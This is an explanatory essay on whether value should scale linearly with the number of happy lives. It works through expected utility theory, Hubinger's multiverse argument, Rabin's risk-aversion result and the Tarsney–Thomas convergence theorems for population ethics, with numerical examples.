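# Fungibility and Linear Returns: Should Value Scale with the Number of Good Outcomes?

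## What does it mean to have linear returns to something valued for its own sake?

In decision theory and ethics, "returns" describe how much value each further unit of something adds. Returns are linear if every unit adds as much as the one before, diminishing if each adds less, and increasing if each adds more. Economists mostly ask about returns to money, but one can ask the same about a final source of value, meaning whatever a person values for its own sake. The running example here is happy lives. Are two happy lives twice as good as one, and does the value of another depend on how many happy people there already are?

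Whether returns are linear matters for any choice that weighs the number of lives against the odds of achieving them, such as the choice between a small but secure future for humanity and a gamble on a vast one. Many people feel that returns to happy lives diminish. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that even these people should act as if their returns were linear, because one universe holds only a tiny part of everything that exists.

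### Reading value off gambles

Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, measures value through choices between gambles. A utility function, written u, gives every outcome a score. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and an agent prefers the gamble with the higher average.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, describe how the scores are assigned. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. B's score depends on the chance of A at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that yields either A or C. If that chance is 3/4, B lies three quarters of the way up from C to A, so u(B) = 3/4 on a scale where u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1.

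John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out. Such a person can compare any two gambles. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. No outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, decides her choice. And if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with a third in the same proportion doesn't change her preference.

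Only the function's scale and starting point are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter, as well as their order. An older entry on expected utility, also under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, shows this with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with free hands scores 10, staying dry but carrying the umbrella scores 5, and getting wet scores 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the scores are changed to 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella comes to 4 and leaving it to 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The result changes because carrying the umbrella is now only a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best, instead of halfway.

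The zero point of a value scale can be set anywhere, so "two happy lives are twice as good as one" has no meaning until someone chooses where zero is. Even without that choice, we can meaningfully say that going from one happy life to two is as large an improvement as going from none to one.

### Three kinds of returns

The table gives the scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 happy lives under three utility functions. The last column applies the lottery method to a choice between 4 happy lives for certain and a gamble that yields either 8 or 1. It shows the probability of getting 8 at which the two options are equally good.

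| Returns | 1 life | 2 lives | 4 lives | 8 lives | Break-even chance of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, u = x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 43% |
| Diminishing, u = √x | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 55% |
| Increasing, u = x² | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 24% |

Suppose someone can either save 4 lives for certain or flip a fair coin to decide whether she saves 8 lives or 1. The coin flip saves 4.5 lives on average, so a person with linear returns chooses it. She is risk-neutral, meaning that she ranks gambles only by the expected number of units. A person with square-root returns chooses the sure 4 lives, because their utility is 2 and the gamble's expected utility is about 1.91. She gives up half a life on average for certainty. A person with squared returns takes the gamble, because its expected utility is 32.5 and the utility of the sure 4 lives is 16.

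If the chance of 8 lives drops to one in three, the expected number falls to 3.33, so the person with linear returns now takes the sure 4, as the cautious person does. The person with squared returns still gambles, because the gamble has an expected value of 22, compared with 16 for the sure 4.

Economists call a function concave if it bends downwards, like the square root, and convex if it bends upwards, like the square. The online essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* illustrates an extreme convex case with a story about a machine whose utility doubles with every added unit of resources. The machine already owns nearly the whole Earth, but it stakes everything on a one-in-eighty-billion chance of seizing the last house.

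### Money and what money is for

That machine's utility function takes resources as its input, but the question about happy lives is not about resources. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known case of diminishing returns is money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper could not. Each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many.

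The usual explanation for diminishing returns to money, as the economist David Friedman puts it in *Why Risk Aversion Isn't*, is that people buy the more important things first, so raising an income from $20,000 to $60,000 does more for them than raising it from $60,000 to $100,000. He adds that we can't infer anything from this about returns to other goods.

A donor can have linear returns to happy lives and still have steeply diminishing returns to money. Suppose she cares only about the number of happy lives and counts each one the same. Her first million dollars would go to the cheapest programme and save 250 people, and her second would go to the next cheapest and save 100. If someone offered to swap her million for a coin flip between two million and nothing, she should refuse, because the sure million saves 250 people and the coin flip saves 175 on average. If she instead needed two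 million dollars to open a vaccine plant that saves nobody until it runs, she would have increasing returns to money over that range, but she would still value lives linearly.

Her utility from m dollars is u(L(m)), where L(m) is the number of lives that m dollars save. Since u is linear, any curvature in her utility from money comes from L. An argument for linear returns to happy lives therefore doesn't support gambling with a budget, and people can be cautious with their savings even if the thousandth happy life matters as much to them as the first.

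### Diminishing returns and aversion to risk

A person is risk-averse about some good if she always prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same amount on average. Within expected utility theory, this is equivalent to having diminishing returns to that good. Suppose she can either save 4 lives for certain or take a coin flip between saving 0 and saving 8. Compared with the sure option, the flip could save four more lives or four fewer. If each further life adds less utility than the last, the four she might gain are worth less than the four she might lose, so she declines the flip. The converse also holds. The theory values a gamble only by its average utility, so if she declines every such gamble, she must have diminishing returns to lives saved.

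Some philosophers think this equation merges two different attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum. In Bengt Hansson's example, retold by Stefánsson and Bradley, a professional gambler refuses to stake his copy of a beloved book on an even chance of three copies or none. When an analyst tells him he must be risk-averse, he replies that this is nonsense because he has no use for the extra copies.

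If mild caution over small stakes comes from the curvature of the utility function u, it implies absurd caution over large ones. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who would, at every level of wealth, turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

Lara Buchak's remedy is to add a second function, which sets how much weight a person gives to what happens only in the better cases. Suppose someone has linear returns to happy lives but weights a one-half chance of doing better as if it were one quarter. She values a coin flip between 1 and 8 lives at the guaranteed 1 plus a quarter of the extra 7, or 2.75, so she takes the sure 4. She chooses as the square-root person does, yet the eighth life matters to her as much as the first. Stefánsson and Bradley reject a separate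 attitude to risk and explain the difference by what people want, since a person can have desires about chances as well as outcomes.

Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that expected utility theory can already distinguish how much a person values each amount under certainty from her attitude to pure risk. They build u from both components, so two people can value wealth identically and still accept different gambles. On their account, anything that follows from the shape of u holds whichever component produced that shape. The same is not true of Buchak's theory, in which part of a person's caution lies outside u. From here on, "diminishing returns" means a downward bend in u, as in the orthodox theory, and someone whose caution is of Buchak's kind needs separate treatment.

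### Fungible, separable, additive

So far x has counted lives as if only their number mattered. This treats happy lives as fungible, or interchangeable, so that a thousand happy lives in Lisbon are exactly as good as a thousand equally happy lives in another galaxy, or as a thousand copies of one such life. Money is the standard example of something fungible. In *Value Receptacles*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell imagines a woman named Connie who can save only one of two poison victims and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. He thinks she has made a moral mistake and ought to feel torn between two people of equal but distinct importance. Chappell objects to her attitude, but fungibility in the present sense requires only ranking worlds by the number of happy lives in them, which a person can do while feeling as torn as he recommends.

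A theory of value is separable if its ranking of two outcomes never depends on what they have in common. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, is not separable. Suppose we can create either one person with welfare 10 or two people with welfare 7 each. If nobody else exists, the averages are 10 and 7, so average utilitarianism prefers the single person. If a hundred distant people with welfare 0 exist whatever we choose, the averages are about 0.10 and 0.14, so it prefers the pair, even though nothing about the three possible people has changed. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of welfare, prefers the pair in both cases because the distant people add the same amount to each total.

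Total utilitarianism is additive, meaning that the value of a world is the sum of the contributions from each individual. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, count it as additive along with critical-level views, on which a life adds value only so far as its welfare exceeds some threshold. They count average utilitarianism as non-additive. The opposing idea is holism. Chappell, in *Value Holism*, defends a version on which the value of adding a life depends on which other lives already exist.

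None of these properties determines the shape of u. A person who ranks worlds by their number of happy lives may have u = x or u = √x, since both functions rank more lives above fewer. The difference affects her choices only under risk. Deriving a ranking of gambles from a ranking of sums takes further assumptions, like those the economist John Harsanyi used in a 1955 theorem.

### What exists beyond anyone's reach

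Several reasons suggest that far more exists than any choice can affect. The first is the past, since nobody can add to or subtract from the lives that are over. The second is the size of the universe. Cosmologists have found no edge to it, and light from distant enough regions has not had time to reach the Earth. Because the universe is expanding, much of what is there will always be out of reach. Nobody knows whether anyone lives there. The third reason, which is more contentious, comes from quantum mechanics, whose equations describe a particle as being in several states at once, although a measurement always finds it in one. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that every possible result of the measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world, and that these branches then develop separately. This is called the many-worlds interpretation, and the branches are called Everett branches. Physicists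 and philosophers dispute it, and rivals such as pilot-wave theory make the same predictions with a single history. If everything that exists includes many universes, distant regions or Everett branches, it is called a "multiverse". An agent's background consists of the units of value in the multiverse that exist whatever she chooses. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population may be large enough to matter in practice.

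### The question at issue

Under u = √x, the first happy life adds 1 to utility and the millionth adds about 0.0005. Suppose a person who values lives this way must choose between a future with four billion happy lives for certain and a coin flip between eight billion and one billion. The proportions are the same as in the table, so she takes the sure four billion. But the table's calculation starts from zero, which assumes that the lives at stake in her choice are the only ones that exist. If they are a tiny addition to a vast number of lives she cannot affect, should she still act on her conviction that the millionth happy life matters less than the first?

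## How can diminishing returns act like linear ones?

Hubinger argued in a short online post of 29 June 2023 that diminishing returns can be almost linear in practice. The millionth happy life may well matter less than the first, but if a vast number of happy lives exist anyway, each further life that anyone could add matters almost exactly as much as the next. He limited the claim to things that are valuable in themselves. Carl Shulman had made a related point in a 2014 post, and Tarsney and Thomas proved comparable results for theories of population value.

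### The premises

Hubinger assumes that a person's utility increases with the total number of happy lives across everything that exists, and that the function is differentiable, which means its curve has a definite slope at every point. He expects most people's returns to diminish, for example logarithmically. The argument wouldn't apply to someone who cared about the number of happy lives in each universe separately, but Hubinger compares this to caring about happy lives per acre. He also assumes that happy lives are fungible, so a life here counts as much as one in a distant Everett branch. He doesn't believe this himself, since he cares about the diversity of human experience, but he thinks the conclusion holds without this assumption.

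The remaining premises are about the world. Hubinger assumes that there is a vast multiverse containing a gigantic but finite number of happy lives. He relies on the Everett interpretation, which he regards as settled science, though he says any sufficiently big multiverse would do. He sets infinite totals aside and expects the argument to work under whichever theory of infinite ethics a person prefers. He also assumes that the total barely changes with anything she does or anything that happens in her universe. He concedes that the argument is most likely to fail here, because people elsewhere who resemble her may choose as she does.

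Any differentiable function is approximately linear over a short enough stretch, so Hubinger concludes that returns within one universe must be linear, with a positive slope. An increasing curve can be flat at a single point, as x³ is at zero, but this can't happen if returns diminish, because the slope could never recover from zero and the curve would stop rising.

### From a curve to a straight line

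Write N for the number of happy lives in the background and n for the local change, the number that her choice adds. Taylor's theorem expresses the utility of the change through the slope of the curve at N and the rate at which that slope changes:

u(N + n) − u(N) = n·u′(N) + ½n²·u″(N) + smaller terms

Here u′(N) is the slope, or roughly the utility that one more life adds at N, and u″(N) is the slope's rate of change, which is negative when returns diminish. If only the first term matters, ten billion further lives add ten times as much utility as one billion. The slope then multiplies all her options by the same factor, so it can't affect her choice. She ranks gambles by the expected number of lives.

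The second term measures the error. Its size relative to the first is half of n times the curvature at N, −u″(N)/u′(N), which economists call absolute risk aversion. If n times the curvature is 0.02, for example, the linear estimate is about 1% too high. In *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, Pratt (1964) related such a measure to the risk premium, the expected value a person would give up to be rid of a risk. For a small risk, the premium is about half the curvature times the variance.

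The table gives the curvature of four functions. Its last column shows how much the value of one more life falls over a range of 10 billion lives if the background is 10¹⁵ (a million billion) lives. The constant k, which sets how quickly the last two functions level off, is 5 billion.

| Utility function | Curvature at N | Fall in the value of a further life |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, u = log x | 1/N | 0.001% |
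| Square root, u = √x | 1/(2N) | 0.0005% |
| Saturating fraction, u = x/(x + k) | 2/(N + k) | 0.002% |
| Exponential saturation, u = 1 − exp(−x/k) | 1/k | 86% |

For the logarithm and for power functions such as the square root, the curvature is a constant divided by N, so a background a thousand times larger makes the error a thousand times smaller. In the last row, the curvature doesn't depend on N, so a larger background doesn't shrink the error.

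### Four billion for certain, or a gamble on ten

Suppose a person with logarithmic utility can either secure 4 billion happy lives for certain or take a gamble with a 50% chance of 10 billion and a 50% chance of none. The gamble adds 5 billion on average. If 1 billion happy lives exist whatever she chooses, the sure option raises the total from 1 billion to 5 billion and her utility by log 5, or 1.61. The gamble has a 50% chance of raising the total to 11 billion, so its expected gain in utility is half of log 11, or 1.20, and she takes the sure option.

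If the background is 10¹⁵, the sure option raises her utility by 4 millionths and the gamble raises it by 5 millionths on average, so she now takes the gamble, even though her utility function hasn't changed.

The next table shows how many lives for certain she would consider exactly as good as the gamble. She gambles whenever this number is above 4 billion. For a risk-neutral person, it is always 5 billion.

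| Background | Logarithm | Square root | Exponential saturation, k = 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.32 billion | 3.66 billion | 2.83 billion |
| 8 billion | 4.00 billion | 4.50 billion | 2.83 billion |
| 100 billion | 4.88 billion | 4.94 billion | 2.83 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.00 billion | 5.00 billion | 2.83 billion |

With logarithmic utility, she switches to the gamble once the background passes 8 billion. With a background of 10¹⁵, she is still slightly cautious, but she would give up only about 12,500 lives out of an expected 5 billion to avoid the risk.

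A background of 8 billion doesn't require a multiverse. The background she needs grows with the stakes, so Hubinger's larger claim about the world becomes important when the stakes are enormous. Suppose she must choose between 4 × 10²⁹ lives for certain and an even chance of 10³⁰. Against a background of 10¹⁵, the sure option adds 33.6 to her expected utility and the gamble adds 17.3, so she takes the sure option. She would gamble only if the background were above 8 × 10²⁹. Someone deciding how to use every galaxy humanity could ever reach therefore needs far more happy lives beyond that reach than someone deciding about one planet.

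### When a larger background does not help

Any differentiable function is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. But differentiability alone doesn't determine how short the stretch must be, so even a number of lives that is tiny compared with the background may be too large for the function to stay nearly straight.

Exponential saturation is a counterexample. On this function, utility rises towards a ceiling, and every k further lives close about 63% of the remaining gap. With a background of N, the utility of a local change n is

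u(N + n) = 1 − exp(−N/k) · exp(−n/k)

The background enters only through the factor exp(−N/k), which is the same for every option. A larger background therefore shrinks all differences in utility by the same proportion and does not change the ranking of gambles. With k = 5 billion and no background, the sure 4 billion lives have a utility of 0.55 and the gamble has 0.43. With a background of 10¹⁵, both options' advantages over doing nothing are extremely small, but their ratio is still 55 to 43.

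This person's choice depends on the size of n compared with k. If k is above about 12.2 billion, she takes the gamble. If k is a trillion, she considers the gamble as good as 4.99 billion lives for certain, so she is almost risk-neutral about stakes of this size. A defender of Hubinger's argument could say that anyone who thinks about the whole multiverse would have a correspondingly large k. But that would be an additional claim about her values, and it doesn't follow from the size of the multiverse.

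The better defence is that exponential saturation with a small k is hard to accept. With k = 5 billion, she prefers 3.5 billion happy lives for certain to a coin flip between none and any number, even 10¹⁰⁰, whether the background is empty or already contains 10¹⁵ happy lives. In the second case, she is also so close to her ceiling that almost any other concern, such as keeping a trivial promise, could outweigh all the lives she might add.

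The slope can become small for other utility functions too. With logarithmic utility and a background of 10¹⁵ happy lives, a further life adds only about 10⁻¹⁵ to utility. This makes no difference to someone comparing numbers of happy lives, but it does if they also value something whose returns have not diminished in the same way. Hubinger's argument concerns how lives trade off against other lives under risk and doesn't settle how much they count against everything else.

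Someone may have good reasons to want a ceiling on value. An essay from the research organisation Forethought describes a "Saturation View" on which total achievable value is bounded above. In a comment, a reader accepted that a genuine bound prevents fanaticism, in which tiny chances of enormous value dominate a decision, but asked why the author had chosen a ceiling over a logarithm. For Hubinger's purposes, a ceiling is harmless if utility approaches it slowly enough. The saturating fraction x/(x + k) never exceeds 1, yet its curvature is 2/(N + k), which falls towards zero as the background N grows. A person with this function would prefer a sure number of lives to a coin flip between none and any number, however large, only if the sure number were larger than N + k. If the background is vast, that is more than she could ever be offered.

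The argument therefore covers only functions whose curvature falls towards zero as N grows. The sum of two exponential saturations, with k = 5 billion and k = 10 billion, has a curvature that falls with N but levels off at 1 in 10 billion, and a person with this function always takes the sure 4 billion. Other functions have a curvature that rises with N. If each further life adds a fixed amount less than the one before, until the slope reaches zero at some maximum M, the curvature is 1/(M − N), and a larger background makes the person more cautious.

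The same test applies to increasing returns. A person with u = x² loves risk when nothing else exists, but her curvature is −1/N, so a large background makes her nearly risk-neutral. The machine in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, whose utility doubles with each unit, has constant negative curvature, so it would stake everything on the last house no matter how much existed elsewhere.

### Kinks, thresholds and an uncertain background

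Hubinger's premise that utility is differentiable excludes kinks, which are points where the slope changes abruptly. Suppose each happy life adds 1 to a person's utility up to a threshold, and ½ after that. If the threshold is 4 billion lives above the background, the sure 4 billion lives add 4 billion to her utility. The gamble has an even chance of adding 10 billion lives, which would add 7 billion to her utility because 6 billion of them count for half. Its expected gain is therefore 3.5 billion, so she takes the sure option. She would do the same for any N if the threshold were still 4 billion lives above the background.

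At a kink, making the stakes smaller doesn't make diminishing returns act like linear ones either. Segal and Spivak (1996), in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, studied people whose risk premium for a small gamble is proportional to its stakes, so halving the stakes halves the premium. On a smooth curve, it would cut the premium to about a quarter. They proved that this kind of risk aversion is equivalent to a certain lack of smoothness in the utility functions that describe a person's choices near a given gamble.

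A kink in the value of happy lives would need some explanation. In *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, Machina (2000) traces kinks in the utility of money to tax bracket boundaries, the option of bankruptcy and plans to buy something large and indivisible. These all concern what money can do for its owner and have no obvious counterpart for something a person values for its own sake. Machina allows that a kink may also be part of a person's basic attitude to risk, which is the remaining possible explanation for a kink in the value of happy lives.

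Even then, she prefers the sure option in the example only if the kink lies between 2 and 6 billion lives above the background. If she thinks the kink is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range of 10¹⁵ lives, the chance that it falls in that interval is 4 in a million, and she prefers the gamble when she averages over all the possibilities.

Uncertainty about the background can make a utility function with a jump act like a linear one. A person might care only whether the total number of happy lives reaches some target. If she knew N, the number of happy lives in the background, adding lives would be worthless to her unless she could add enough to reach the target. But if every value of N across a wide range around the target is equally likely, each life she adds raises the probability of reaching it by the same tiny amount. She should then maximise the expected number of lives, even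 though her utility function is flat except for one jump.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023) proved a far more general result about money in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*. It applies to anyone who prefers more money to less and takes into account the uncertainty in the rest of her wealth. If that uncertainty is large and doesn't make extreme losses too improbable, accepting a small favourable gamble gives her a better chance of finishing above any given level of wealth, so she should accept it whatever the shape of her utility function. For an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, a standard deviation of about $200 in her other wealth is enough under one common bell-shaped distribution.

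Their result also covers rank-dependent theories, such as Buchak's, which give extra weight to worse outcomes. Hubinger's argument doesn't apply to people with these preferences if they know the background. Someone with linear utility who treats a one-half chance of doing better as one quarter values the gamble at 2.5 billion lives above the background, however large the background is. Machina explains why smoothness in u can't make her risk-neutral: rank-dependent preferences have kinks at every gamble.

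The theorem of Mu and colleagues doesn't transfer directly to happy lives, because it assumes that the background can fall without limit, but the number of happy lives can't go below zero. For example, a person with exponential saturation ranks the sure 4 billion above the gamble for every possible background, so no uncertainty about the background can change her mind.

For other people, uncertainty about N can restore the caution that a large background removes. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility is almost sure that the background is 10¹⁵, but gives a chance of one in 100,000 to its being only 1 billion. The sure option is better by 0.41 in the small world, while the gamble is better by only one millionth in the large world. The small world's difference is still larger after weighting by probability, so she takes the sure 4 billion. With square-root utility, the small world would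 need a probability of about 0.6% to change the choice. The conflict disappears if even the smallest background she takes seriously is above 8 billion, but it returns with larger stakes. A person with logarithmic returns to happy lives may need to be extremely confident that the multiverse is vast before she takes such gambles, so a dispute among physicists about the Everett interpretation can matter to her even if she finds the interpretation very probable.

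### Small stakes in economics

Economists have long known that people who maximise expected utility should be nearly risk-neutral about small sums. As Mu and colleagues recount, Arrow and Pratt showed that anyone with a twice-differentiable utility function accepts every gamble that is favourable on average if the stakes are small enough. This is because the expected gain shrinks in proportion to the stakes, while the risk premium shrinks with their square. For example, a person with logarithmic utility and $10,000 accepts an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. She keeps accepting as both amounts grow in proportion, up to a loss of $909 against a gain of $1,000.

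Arrow and Pratt shrink the gamble while holding a person's wealth fixed, whereas Hubinger enlarges the background while holding the gamble fixed. With a logarithmic or power utility function, both changes have the same effect because only the ratio of the stakes to the total matters. With exponential saturation, a person is still risk-neutral about small enough gambles, but no increase in the background makes them risk-neutral about a larger one.

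Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, used the result about small stakes to criticize how economists explain caution. The previous section described the absurd refusals that follow if a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, explain these refusals with a short derivation. If a person turns down the $100 bet, the next $110 would add no more utility than her last $100 did. Because her returns diminish, a dollar at the top of this $210 range must then be worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom.

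The same holds for the next $210, and for every $210 after that. When she is $2,100 richer, a further dollar is worth at most 39% of what it is worth to her now, and when she is $21,000 richer, it is worth less than a ten-thousandth. Adding up these shrinking amounts shows that no gain can be worth more to her than 2,310 times what a dollar is worth to her now. As she loses money, each dollar becomes more valuable at the same rate, so a loss of $1,680 outweighs any possible gain. She must therefore refuse any coin flip on which she could lose $1,680, even if she could win a billion.

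The consequences are strange even if someone refuses the gamble only below a certain level of wealth. Mu and colleagues cite the case of someone who rejects the $100 gamble whenever she has less than $300,000. If she has less than $290,000, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

Rabin's cautious person resembles the person with exponential saturation. She refuses the same gamble however rich she becomes, so her curvature can't fall towards zero. If we replace dollars with happy lives, someone who refuses an even chance of losing 100 lives or adding 110, whatever the background, must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 lives or adding any number. This also supports Hubinger's conclusion. Someone with diminishing returns to the total who finds the second refusal monstrous has to accept the smaller gamble against at least some backgrounds.

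Yet people do refuse small favourable gambles, and being wealthy doesn't seem to stop them. Mu and colleagues report that 71% of surveyed bank clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, rejected a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. The gamble is worth $25 on average, and its risk would lower that value by only about one cent for a person with logarithmic utility and $10 million. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who prefer more money to less but refuse such gambles must be considering them in isolation from the rest of their wealth. The feeling that returns to happy lives diminish may have a similar origin. People may form it while imagining a planet with a few billion people, without considering what it implies about a total that includes everyone else.

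The main reply to Rabin is that his calculation depends on what the utility function takes as its input. Cox and Sadiraj point out that the axioms of expected utility don't specify this. The absurd refusals follow if a person applies her utility function to final wealth, but not if she applies it to gains and losses. Cox and Sadiraj construct a utility function over gains and losses for someone who, at every level of wealth, needs a possible gain of about $149 to risk $100 on a coin flip. She refuses to risk $100 to gain $110, but she will risk $1,680 to gain $3,412, which is cautious but not absurd.

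Rubinstein makes the same reply in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, comparing two ways of presenting one risk. A person who already has a given sum may refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. But if she started with nothing and had to choose between that sum for certain and a lottery yielding either $10 less or $11 more, she might take the lottery, reasoning that such a small uncertainty hardly affects the result. Hubinger reasons very similarly about happy lives.

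Rubinstein also points out a problem with treating the two cases differently. Suppose someone starts with nothing and chooses the lottery, but receives it in two steps, first $1,000 and then the chance to lose $10 or gain $11. She may back out before the second step. She wanted the risk when she had nothing but no longer wants it once she has $1,000, so her preferences at the two levels of wealth don't determine what she will do. Some decision theorists go further and regard a utility function over gains and losses as a departure from expected utility theory.

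A person who values happy lives must also choose whether to apply a curved function to the total, N + n, as Hubinger assumes, or to the local change n alone. If her utility is logarithmic in the total, she will take the gamble on 10 billion lives when the background N is large enough. If she instead applies the square root to the local change, she values that gamble the same as a certain 2.5 billion lives, so she will take the sure 4 billion however many happy lives exist elsewhere.

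## Does the argument carry over to theories of population value?

Hubinger's argument uses the number of happy lives and leaves out how happy each one is. Theories of population value usually start from welfare, or how well a life goes for the person living it, and several are not additive. Tarsney and Thomas proved that most of the non-additive theories they examined agree with some additive theory when the background population is large enough. They credit Carl Shulman with sketching the argument, without the theorems, in a 2014 blog post. Shulman considered average utilitarianism and theories on which further lives have diminishing value, and he suggested past animals and distant civilisations as the background population.

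### Ways to value a population

In the table, a life with welfare 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

| Theory | Value of a population | Additive? |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The sum of everyone's welfare | Yes |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | The sum, over all people, of welfare minus a fixed critical level c | Yes |
| Prioritarianism | A sum in which a gain in welfare counts for more the worse off the person is | Yes |
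| Average utilitarianism | Total welfare divided by the number of people | No |
| Variable-value views | Average welfare times a factor that grows with population size but levels off | No |
| Egalitarian views | Total or average welfare minus a penalty for inequality | No |

Much of the interest in non-additive theories comes from the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit described in 1984. It holds that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism implies this because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed total. Average utilitarianism doesn't, because the larger population has lower average welfare.

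Average utilitarianism has its own problems. In *Repugnancy, Marginalism, Transitivity, and Population Ethics*, Wiśniewski (2015) discusses the Ecstatic Psychopath, the happiest person in the world. Everyone else lowers the average, so average utilitarianism implies that the best population would be the psychopath alone. The philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced variable-value views in 1983 as a compromise, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng later discussed one of them. These views resemble total utilitarianism when few people exist and average utilitarianism when many do. Their rationale, Wiśniewski explains, is that a further happy person adds less value the more people there already are. Hurka mentions a duty to preserve humanity that becomes less pressing as humanity grows. Among views in population ethics, these are the most similar to that of Hubinger's person with diminishing returns to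 happy lives.

### How further lives change an average

Average utilitarianism is the simplest case. Suppose N background lives have an average welfare of a, and someone adds n lives with welfare w. Total welfare rises from Na to Na + nw, and N + n people now share it, so the average changes by

(Na + nw)/(N + n) − a = n(w − a)/(N + n)

If n is small compared with N, the denominator stays close to N, and the change is roughly n(w − a)/N. Adding 20 billion lives has 1.99998 times the effect of adding 10 billion against a background of 10¹⁵ lives, but only 1.33 times the effect against a background of 10 billion. The fraction n/(N + n) has the same form as the saturating fraction in the previous section, but here the size of the background population determines how quickly returns diminish. The formula is exact, so no Taylor approximation is needed.

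In Hubinger's argument the slope is always positive, but for an average utilitarian it has the same sign as w − a. If the background lives average 5, each added life at welfare 4 makes the world worse by almost the same amount, and ten billion such lives do about ten times as much damage as one billion. So an average utilitarian can have linear returns to happy lives and still want fewer of them. If the background averages −5, adding lives at −4 makes the world better, although those lives are bad for the people who live them.

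Her view on whether to add happy people therefore depends on how well distant strangers live. Tarsney and Thomas consider two hypotheses about these background lives. If most belong to small animals that die young, average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative, so nearly all happy lives would raise it. If most belong to members of advanced alien civilisations, the average could be anywhere from very low to very high.

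### Improving ten billion lives or adding a trillion

To illustrate the dispute between average and total utilitarianism, Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with welfare 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or leave them as they are and create new people with welfare 1.5. Suppose we can create a trillion new people. If nobody else exists, the first option gives an average of 2 and the second an average of about 1.495. The average utilitarian would choose the first option however many new people we could create, since the second can never raise the average above 1.5.

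If 10¹⁵ background lives with welfare 0 also exist, raising the ten billion brings the average to 0.00002, while adding the trillion brings it to about 0.0015, so she now chooses to add people. Compared with the status quo, adding the trillion is about 149.85 times as large an improvement as raising the ten billion. For a total utilitarian it is exactly 150 times as large, because it adds 1.5 trillion units of welfare instead of 10 billion. The switch already happens once there are more than about 3.4 billion background lives.

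If the background were at welfare 3, she would make the opposite choice. The trillion new people would then be 1.5 below average, so adding them would be worse than doing nothing, and adding two trillion would be about twice as bad. Raising the welfare of the ten billion would still be an improvement.

With the background population included, the Ecstatic Psychopath is also no longer a troubling case for average utilitarianism. If we can add either the psychopath alone at welfare 100, or the psychopath and a billion others at 90, an average utilitarian prefers the psychopath alone when the world is otherwise empty, but prefers to add everyone when there are 10¹⁵ background lives at 0.

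### What the theorems establish

Tarsney and Thomas define convergence relative to a type of background, such as "all backgrounds with average welfare 0". A theory converges with an additive theory if, whenever the additive theory ranks adding one population above adding another, the original theory does too, given any large enough background of that type.

They point out two weaknesses in this definition. The background size needed depends on the options, so no single background guarantees agreement about every choice. And if the additive theory ranks two options equally, convergence doesn't settle how the original theory ranks them. Suppose the background has an average welfare of 0, and we can either raise ten billion people from 1 to 2 or add another ten billion at 1. Both options have the same total welfare, so total utilitarianism is indifferent. Average utilitarianism always favours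 raising the existing people, because the same total is then divided among fewer lives. If we allowed enough ties, convergence would become trivial, because every theory converges with a theory that never ranks anything above anything else.

How a theory ranks gambles depends on the differences in value between outcomes as well as their order. Tarsney and Thomas therefore prove a second kind of convergence for most of these theories, in which ratios between differences in value approach those of the additive theory, as 149.85 approaches 150 in the example.

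As the background population grows, average utilitarianism converges with critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level equal to the background's average welfare. Variable-value views converge with the same theory, because a large background brings their factor for population size close to its ceiling, where further lives hardly change it. For average utilitarianism, the theorem includes a formula for how large the background must be, which gives the 3.4 billion in the example. No such formula covers all variable-value views, because the population size at which the factor levels off can be arbitrarily large.

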